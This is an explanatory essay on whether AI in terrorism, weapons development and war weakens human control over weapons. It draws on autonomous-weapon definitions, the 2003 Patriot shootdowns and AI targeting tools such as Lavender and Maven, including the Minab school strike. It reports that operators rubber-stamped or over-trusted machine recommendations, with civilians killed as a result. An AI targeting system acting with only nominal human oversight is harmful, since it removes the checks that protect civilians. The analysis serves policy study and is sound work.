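# How AI in terrorism, weapons-making and war could weaken human control over military technology

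## What human control over weapons means and three ways AI could weaken it

Human control over weapons is people's ability to decide who gets a weapon, when an armed force uses it and what it hits. Armies, arms makers and some armed groups now use artificial intelligence (AI). Many officials, lawyers and campaigners fear that AI in terrorism, weapons development and war could leave people with less real control over military technology, which would make all three more dangerous.

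The word "real" matters because people can keep formal control over weapons after losing it in practice. For example, an officer might have to approve every attack but have only a few seconds for each one and no way to check the information. That officer may have no control over the attacks, despite signing the orders.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

Most of the debate so far has been about autonomous weapons, but people often use the term for different machines. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US lawmakers, notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of these weapons.

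The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means attack. A weapon that an operator can override still counts if it could continue without further input. The definition depends on the operator's role and has little to do with how advanced the machine is. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous", even if software finds and tracks potential targets, times the shot and steers the weapon over the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too broad to qualify.

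The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, instead defines autonomous weapons by what triggers the strike. Under the definition in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person switches the weapon on, and sensor readings that match a generalized "target profile" (a shape, a heat pattern, a radar signal) then trigger the force. The user does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what the weapon will hit, when, or where. A weapon can meet this definition without AI, as land mines do, though the Pentagon's directive excludes them. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only lock on to a target someone has already defined. The ICRC also treats decision-support systems separately, since these propose targets or actions for a person to approve or reject.

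A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area and then dives into its target. Israel's Harpy, built to destroy air-defence radars, can circle for up to two and a half hours, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021). Whether such a munition is an autonomous weapon under the two definitions depends on its orders. If an operator has located one radar and orders the munition to wait for a good moment and hit it, it is not autonomous under either definition. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* interprets the American rule the same way. If the order is to patrol a district and attack any radar of a certain type, the munition is autonomous under both definitions.

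The hard case lies between those orders and uses the same hardware. The operator picks out one air-defence battery whose radars are all switched off, and sends the munition to circle until one of them transmits. A Pentagon lawyer could call this semi-autonomous because the operator selected the battery and planned the flight so that no other radar was likely to come within the seeker's range. On a natural reading of the ICRC's wording, it is autonomous, because a signal triggers the strike and the operator knows neither which radar will transmit nor when. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* describes a similar problem within the American categories alone, since many existing weapons fit several of them depending on the mode in which they run.

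The label affects whether a weapon needs senior review. A new autonomous weapon generally needs the approval of three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before troops receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive it in cases of urgent military need. Gubrud (2015) objected that the exemption in an earlier version of the policy permitted semi-autonomous weapons intended to kill people. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) urged the US government to limit the waivers. The policy may change, since DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Trump administration gave the Pentagon 90 days in 2026 to rewrite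 it.

### Control or judgment

Discussions of control often use the image of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives a pistol as the plainest case of a human in the loop, since it doesn't fire until someone pulls the trigger. The entry also describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area. A commander can switch the gun off, but the entry classes the human as out of the loop because no person can watch and react at the gun's speed.

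The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the directive. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that he and his colleagues left the phrase out on purpose. The American standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other states, and the campaigners who want a treaty, prefer "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand what a weapon does, foresee its effects and be able to stop it. The US government has consistently opposed that standard because, Horowitz writes, many precision-guided weapons already in service would not meet it.

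He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then uses image recognition to find an aircraft and cannot be recalled. This meets the American standard because two people have exercised judgment, but it does not meet the standard of meaningful human control, at least where stopping the weapon is concerned. Horowitz replies that the same is true of the radar-guided missiles that air forces fire today, and he is right if recall is the essence of control. But an artillery crew that cannot recall a shell still knows roughly where it will land. The ICRC worries about users who cannot know where their weapon will strike, and it worries more as the launching officer leaves open a larger area, a longer time and a wider range of targets.

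The directive does require a weapon to finish its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or request more input. The ICRC wants tighter limits. It would ban weapons designed to target people and weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and it would keep the rest away from civilians. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* adds that earlier decisions cannot replace control during use, so designers may have to keep some weapons running at human speed. The dispute over wording reflects a disagreement about timing. Horowitz thinks a responsible decision before launch can be enough, while his critics want someone able to judge and intervene until the weapon strikes.

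### Strike, force and access

Both standards concern control over a single attack. Two other kinds of control are at least as important to the claim about AI, but people debating autonomous weapons tend not to distinguish them from the first kind.

Control over a strike is an operator's or commander's ability to judge, direct and halt a particular attack. A drone operator exercises it by calling off a missile after seeing a bus turn into the road. Control over a force is a government's ability to decide when, where and how far its armed forces fight. A defence minister exercises it by telling a frigate's captain to follow a foreign warship but fire only in self-defence. Control over access is the ability of states and firms to decide who can obtain or build a weapon, through measures such as armoury locks and export licences. Under Directive 3000.09, foreign sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous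 weapons must pass a technology security review.

Each kind of control can fail while the others hold. A terrorist who steers a shop-bought drone into a crowd has excellent control over the strike, but control over access has failed. A government may keep every missile under guard and never start a war it did not choose, while its operators approve attacks they cannot properly judge.

### Three routes to weaker control

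Terrorism weakens control by taking weapons outside state command. A non-state armed group, meaning an organised force that does not belong to a state, usually lacks the instructors, engineers and pilots that an army has. AI could fill some of those gaps, with a chatbot replacing the instructor or recognition software replacing the pilot. The extra ability a person gains from AI, compared with using other tools, is called uplift. Once the group has its weapon, no minister can order it to cease fire and no government lawyer reviews its targets. The laws of war also bind armed groups, but a group that sets out to kill civilians has already decided to ignore them. States mostly have to act earlier, by controlling access, which is difficult with software. *Warfare* notes that the computer vision in a self-driving car is very similar to what a weapon needs to find a target, so firms that improve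 consumer products also advance military ones. Export licences for missiles do not control the spread of this consumer technology.

AI can reduce the skill and labour needed to develop weapons by searching through many candidate designs, writing guidance code and explaining unfamiliar techniques to newcomers. More people can then attempt the work, and safeguards that rely on experts being scarce stop fewer of them. For states that build weapons lawfully, the problem is that reviews may not keep up with development. The Pentagon's senior review begins only at formal development, and Horowitz stresses that the directive puts no limits on research, prototyping or experiments. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms requires a new review, which suits a missile that changes every few years better than software that changes every few weeks. With machine learning, the ICRC is especially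 concerned about weapons whose functioning can change after activation, because the user then cannot foresee what they will attack. Development can therefore weaken control over what a weapon attacks as well as over who can build one.

War could weaken human control through competition. Human approval takes time and often needs a radio link that the enemy can jam. The side that drops this step shoots sooner and can keep shooting when the link fails, which gives its opponent a strong reason to do the same. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, is a small and fairly uncontroversial example. Horowitz explains that a sailor normally directs it but switches it to automatic when more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track. The ICRC finds that most autonomous weapons in use today resemble the Phalanx. Militaries use them against missiles, radars or warships, mostly where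 there are no civilians, and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries develop offensive weapons with a wider range of targets.

The way armed forces organise themselves reflects this incentive. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to reach an initial capability by October 1, 2027, and that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate in time. These plans are good evidence that the Pentagon is in a hurry, but they do little to show that humans are losing control, because an uncrewed aircraft may well have a pilot on the ground who makes every decision.

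Showing that a machine chose its own target is difficult. A United Nations panel reported that in Libya in March 2020, retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar came under attack from drones or from autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to an operator. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* cites the passage as a clear sign that such technology is coming into use. But the panel wrote of drones "or" autonomous weapons and described how the munitions had been programmed, so its wording does not establish that any Kargu-2 chose its own target.

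### The return path

The other half of the claim is that weaker control adds to the original dangers. In war, a strike that nobody intended can look deliberate to the people it hits. If they retaliate, the conflict escalates, meaning that its violence, scope or stakes increase, and a government that lost control of one strike now has less control over its forces. The ICRC lists several possible causes of such a strike, including hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions between opposing weapons.

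Someone could deliberately cause some of these accidents. An incident with an autonomous weapon might lead other countries to restrict American bases or overflights. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued in a June letter to Hegseth that this increases the risk that a foreign adversary will manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident.

Armies that field cheap munitions in great numbers will lose some to capture, theft and corrupt sale, which could put them in terrorists' hands. A munition that needs no trained crew is more useful to whoever ends up with it. The directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms partly for this reason. In weapons development, a state that suspects its rival has cut back on testing has a reason to cut back too, and both then own weapons they understand less well. Most of this is reasoning about incentives, which is plausible but much harder to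 document than a weapon's design.

The Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written to advise philanthropic donors, traces similar pathways. It calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" and describes how faster decisions, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly), accidents in complex systems and military competition could lead to war between great powers or nuclear war. Because it focuses on strategic risks, it advises donors to support confidence-building measures between the leading military powers rather than a treaty ban. The report is useful for understanding how war could weaken control, but it puts much less weight on who can get hold of a weapon.

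*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, adapts a method that climate scientists use. It divides risk into hazard (the source of harm), exposure (who or what is within reach), vulnerability (how easily those exposed come to harm) and response (the measures that reduce the risk). A weapon's level of autonomy is one driver of hazard, along with its payload, range and time in operation. These drivers can add up, compound one another, or cascade, with one setting off the next. For example, a remote off-switch on a long-range munition is a response that lowers the risk, but if the enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer use the switch or see what the munition is doing. The framework captures that interaction better than a single chain of causes and effects can. It cannot supply the likelihood of each event, and the paper acknowledges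 that it is hard to say which global community should decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What a case has to show

A diagram of pathways shows only what could happen. To judge whether a particular event supports the claim, we need to know which kind of control weakened, how it weakened, what the evidence is, and whether AI was the cause. The evidence is often poor. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) studied 24 loitering munitions using public sources and found that manufacturers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop who can abort the strike. They suspected that this control was sometimes "more nominal than meaningful", but warned that the published information was too limited to show what operators actually do.

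They found references to AI in only two of the munitions they catalogued, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2, yet they concluded that decades of sensor-based targeting had already reduced people's control over particular strikes. Mines and the Phalanx also show that automation can weaken control without AI. Even an alarming event is weak evidence about AI's effect if older software or a printed manual would have made it just as likely. AI's distinctive effect may be to widen the range of tasks that can be automated. A simple receiver can recognise a radar by its signal, and a radar is nearly always a military object. Telling a tank from a tractor on a village road takes image recognition, and a mistake there is far more likely to kill a civilian.

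## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: operators who could intervene but did not

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A computer classifies what its radar detects, and a small crew oversees the launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three of the coalition's own aircrew. People could have stopped both attacks, so the shootdowns are a good test of how well a human veto works when the machine is wrong.

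Crews can run a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot and similar systems, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that briefly entered service in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where speed mattered far more than the risk of a mistake. The Patriot works lower down, in crowded skies where its computer is more likely to misidentify something.

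When the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the dangers of automation in air defence, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training to be more cautious.

### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol coming straight at them that wrongly identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for identifying these missiles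 were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the descending aircraft met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq much more closely.

The battery then sent a radio challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

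The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. Patriot crews also learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The crew fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot, and did. The crew broke no rules, since they were allowed to fire in self-defence. Yet the inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have withheld approval, but that meant waiting while a missile appeared to be flying at them.

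### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. They left the computers in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone made a launcher ready again. This precaution contributed to the second shootdown on 2 April.

Radar interference had produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the computers were still in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, and the first launcher to become ready fired.

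There was no ballistic missile to hit, and Hawley believes that the interceptor's seeker searched for one and found the F/A-18 instead. Scharre treats this as only a possibility, because Army investigators could not explain why the interceptor hit the fighter. The strike killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and made in hindsight. He doubted that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18, since their screen had shown a ballistic missile.

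Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Americans had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. The incident is a small example of how a weapon that threatens the wrong target can provoke an attack in return.

### Automation bias and the empty veto

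Army investigators thought automation bias helped cause the shootdowns. Scharre quotes an internal investigation that criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence, worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. He asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

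Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect this of anyone. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and the less of the work they do themselves, the longer they take to notice a fault and respond. The Army made the problem worse after 1991 by shortening training and using less experienced crews. It taught them largely through rote drills, which prepared them to carry out procedures quickly but gave them little practice at spotting false alarms.

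Accident investigations are limited evidence of automation bias because they cannot show what the same crew would have done without the computer's label. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little other information, so ignorance may explain their decision just as well as misplaced trust. Later tests give Hawley's view stronger support. He reports that similar incidents still occurred with upgraded Patriot software, especially when operators faced unexpected situations they had not trained for.

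Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that an operator's veto is meaningful only if the operator understands how the system chooses targets, knows enough about the surrounding situation, and can question the machine's choice. The tactical director did not understand what the system would do at the crucial moment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not see enough of the airspace, and their training discouraged them from questioning the system. Hawley concludes that an automated system is, in practice, fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained.

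### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate computer can produce mostly false alarms if it tracks far more friendly objects than hostile ones. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. It gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1, although its counts work out to about 4,600 to 1.

Suppose that 4,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every enemy missile, and that the computer always recognises the missile but also flags one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile. It will then raise five alarms, four of them false. So 80% of the alarms are false, even though the computer classifies 99.9% of the friendly aircraft correctly. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 4,000 for half the alarms to be real, and to about 1 in 400,000 for 99% of them to be real.

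The rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and the Board's public summary does not give the actual rate. Patriots fired on far fewer friendly aircraft than one might expect from this example. But the Board estimated that the 60 deployed batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to cause a shootdown eventually.

Operators could trust the same computer much more in a war with heavy missile attacks. If each attack mixed 100 enemy missiles with 100 friendly aircraft, the computer would raise about one false alarm in every ten attacks. The Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy attacks, but the Board found them a poor match for Iraq.

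A crew facing mostly false alarms needs independent evidence before it fires, and IFF should have provided it. But the Patriot's computer already counted the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the Tornado's faulty equipment both helped cause the alarm and removed a safeguard against it.

### Can engineers prevent these accidents?

Scharre, who helped write US policy on autonomous systems before moving to a think tank, argues that better engineering can make such accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them. He relies on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, one failure sets off the next before anyone can react. Designers cannot test every interaction, so with enough use some accident will happen.

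Scharre's second argument is about how much damage a fault can do before someone stops it. He imagines a fault that makes a radar-hunting weapon mistake friendly objects for enemy radars. A loitering munition with this fault can destroy only one wrong target, but a reusable drone that chooses its own targets could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. Other drones of the same type would have the same fault, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. The Patriot crews made mistakes, but people could also halt the system. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous version might have shot down many more aircraft.

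*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, disputes the first argument. It blames a development process in which engineers fix the requirements early and soldiers try the product only near the end, when changes are expensive. IFF had performed badly in training exercises long before the Tornado was shot down. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot computer let through a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at a barracks in Saudi Arabia. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent.

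The study is persuasive about the Tornado shootdown, and Scharre accepts that better design and training could have prevented the IFF failure and the crew's excessive trust. Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown better, since false tracks from nearby radars were much harder to predict. Scharre's second argument does not depend on which explanation is right, because an autonomous weapon can repeat a preventable error as quickly as an unavoidable one.

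Stopping a weapon is also harder than his argument may suggest. The first attempt to restrain the Patriots did not prevent another shootdown ten days later. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that approval, so the rule effectively took the Patriots out of the war. Hawley writes that, luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down.

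### Air defence as a precedent

According to Hawley, a US rule already required automated air defences to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

Bode and Watts argue that air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries use, have lowered the standard of human control more widely. They catalogued 28 systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that as computers took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. Militaries came to accept this smaller role as normal without openly debating it. Bode and Watts fear that these habits will undermine efforts to write meaningful human control into international law.

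Their evidence that operators' role has shrunk is good. It is harder to show that governments apply the habits of missile defence to other weapons, where operators may have more time but civilians are often closer. The hurried approval of AI-proposed targets tests that claim more directly.

### The case for automated defence

The Patriots also protected people. The Defense Science Board found that they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that only a highly automated system can cope when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. A crew that checked each one could be overwhelmed.

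The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made training much longer, and that operators still changed jobs before they became truly proficient. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure, which would help regardless of the Patriot's operating mode.

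People also misidentify aircraft when the computer's information is correct. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. They fired about four minutes after it first appeared on radar. Trusting the computer more might have saved the airliner.

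But human error does not fully explain the Vincennes case. *Machine Failing* describes how an engineer argued in the 1970s for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost, so operators had to compare altitude readings themselves during a fight. The system may also have moved the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing, without alerting the crew. Bode and Watts add that the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis system, and held fire because the airliner was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

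Unlike modern AI, the Patriot's computer in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data, so the shootdowns cannot show that AI weakened anyone's control. Modern image recognition might have distinguished a Tornado from a missile more reliably, but it might also have been harder to check. Investigators could examine the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, whereas Scharre describes patterns that looked like static to people, which neural networks labeled as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

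The Patriot crews lost control over particular strikes either because they had about a minute to judge an alarm with little independent information, or because they did not realise what an order would make the system do. The official investigations are strong evidence for what happened, but weaker evidence for what the operators were thinking. Commanders kept control over the force as a whole, since they were able to stop every Patriot from firing once they decided to.

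## AI-generated target lists in Gaza and later wars

The Patriot crews had little time to judge an object that seemed to be flying straight at them. Officers who plan air strikes usually have more, because buildings don't move and the attacker chooses when to strike. In Gaza and Iran, however, software has helped Israeli and American officers find targets far faster than earlier staffs could. Both militaries maintain that people still make the decisions, but critics doubt that those people check much before they approve a strike.

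### From data to a strike

A targeting decision-support system combines data about places, such as satellite images and records of each building's use, with data about people, such as their phone contacts and movements. To find members of an armed group, engineers can train a machine-learning model on the data of known members. The model detects patterns these members share, perhaps frequent changes of phone or regular contact with a certain commander, and scores everyone else on how closely they fit. Someone sets a threshold, and the software lists everyone who scores above it. An officer then reviews each name, a commander weighs the expected civilian deaths against the military value of the strike, and an aircrew carries it out.

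The score measures only how closely a person resembles a fighter. A fighter's brother, or a plumber who works for several commanders, may have much the same phone records as a fighter. Suppose a threshold of 90 out of 100 produces 1,000 names, 50 of them wrong, and a threshold of 80 produces 5,000 names, 750 of them wrong. With the lower threshold, the army finds 3,300 more fighters but also lists 700 more people by mistake. Commanders must decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, however good the software is.

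### Lavender and the Gospel

Much of what outsiders know about the use of such a system comes from *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war told him about Lavender, a program for finding suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. It gave people a score from 1 to 100, according to the summary in Fortune (2024), and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes, for possible air strikes.

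The officers said that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Early in the war, the army nonetheless gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer said that humans often acted as a "rubber stamp" (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). That officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The Conversation describes another program, Where's Daddy?, that alerted the army when a listed man came home, often to his family. +972 Magazine also reported that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter it attacked.

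Common Dreams explains that the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings rather than people as targets. Abraham had written about it in a 2023 article excerpted by Longreads (2023). A former intelligence officer said it produced targets almost automatically and made a "mass assassination factory" possible. Another source said the army knew how many civilians each strike on a home was likely to kill.

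The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected much of this in a written reply to the Guardian. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

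Only a small part of this account rests on documents. The size of the list, the error rate, the 20-second checks and the number of civilian deaths permitted all come from anonymous testimony. One document is *The Human–Machine Team*, a book that the head of an important Israeli intelligence unit published under a pseudonym in 2021. In it the officer complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, according to a passage from Abraham's article reproduced by Progressive Hub. The book is evidence that a senior officer wanted faster targeting, but not of how the army later used Lavender. The IDF's reply is also a document, but it mostly sets out the rules and gives no figure for how long a check took.

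The two accounts can both be partly right, since officers can skip a check that their directives require, but they contradict each other on what the software did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, judges that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, and says that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Six first-hand accounts are substantial evidence that some officers barely checked Lavender's output, but weaker evidence for any exact number. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of a personal habit.

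### The arithmetic of review

If Lavender listed 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, it listed 3,700 people by mistake. The reports do not say how many of the people on the list the army attacked, so this is not an estimate of deaths. The mistakes could include people with a loose link to an armed group as well as people with none.

As with the Patriot's false alarms, a list can be this unreliable even if the software rarely flags a civilian. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so 3,700 people listed by mistake would be less than 0.2% of the population.

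The time needed to check the list depends on what a check involves. The table applies four durations per check to all 37,000 names, assuming 50 reviewers who each work eight hours a day. Only the 20-second figure comes from testimony, and the longer ones are assumptions.

| Time per name | Total staff time | Working days for 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | about half a day |
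| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 8 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 46 days |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | 185 days |

A half-hour check takes 90 times as long as a 20-second one, which helps explain why an army might skip it. But the army has to check only the people it is about to attack. If it attacked 100 listed people a day, half-hour checks would take 50 hours, or the work of about seven analysts. If one name in ten were wrong, the army would spend five hours of staff time for each mistake that a perfect check could catch. Real checks would miss some mistakes, and some would take longer than half an hour. Even so, a shortage of staff is a poor explanation for a 20-second check in a large intelligence service. Analysts can usually examine whether someone is a fighter well before the final decision to strike, so only that decision has to be hurried when his location is known briefly.

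The 20 seconds were spent checking that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman whom the software had listed by mistake, but not a male civilian.

The army's tolerance for civilian deaths could matter far more than the software's errors. In 100 strikes on junior fighters, a 10% error rate would mean ten attacks on the wrong person. The limit the officers described, 15 civilian deaths per strike, would permit up to 1,500 deaths even if Lavender identified every target correctly. Actual deaths could be lower, and the IDF denies setting such limits by category.

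### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States has been much more open about its own system. Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, and the software company Palantir now builds the project's main product, the Maven Smart System. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, dates the first public link between Maven and particular American strikes to February 2024. After US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, an official said that machine learning had helped to identify them.

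*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. In 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, which a person is supposed to validate. On one screen, the user can then compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Users can also query the data and look for patterns in thousands of detections with the help of a language model from Anthropic, which later fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

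In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It did so with about 20 people, while the earlier cell had drawn on more than 2,000. Commanders can use the freed staff to check targets more carefully or to process more targets.

US forces certainly had more targets in Iran. They hit 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House's total for the first 38 days was more than 13,000, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). That is about 340 a day, within the CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 that Al-Monitor (2026) reported. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says that armies had been using AI in targeting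 for years and that the new element was this scale and pace.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that the campaign used AI tools, which he said sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer predicted people would remember the campaign as the first large one "really driven" by AI. Palantir sells the system, Maven, so this is partly advertising. Maven's support for the campaign is well documented, but the published totals do not separate the targets it proposed, out of 13,000, from those that analysts already had on file. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would tell Al-Monitor how well the system had performed.

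### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports, including one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), put the death toll at 175 or more. A United Nations fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. It concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). The US government did not respond to the mission's requests for information and has not formally accepted responsibility, although President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made".

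The school stood on the same block as a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it. The first explanation, reported by The New York Times (2026) in March, came from a preliminary military inquiry that blamed outdated information. Investigators did not yet know why anyone had used it or who had failed to verify it. Just Security traces the error to the way the Defense Intelligence Agency had coded the site. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

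In October a Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role in the strike to Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays its main findings, which came from people involved in the internal review. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the sites to strike on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, did not assess the site.

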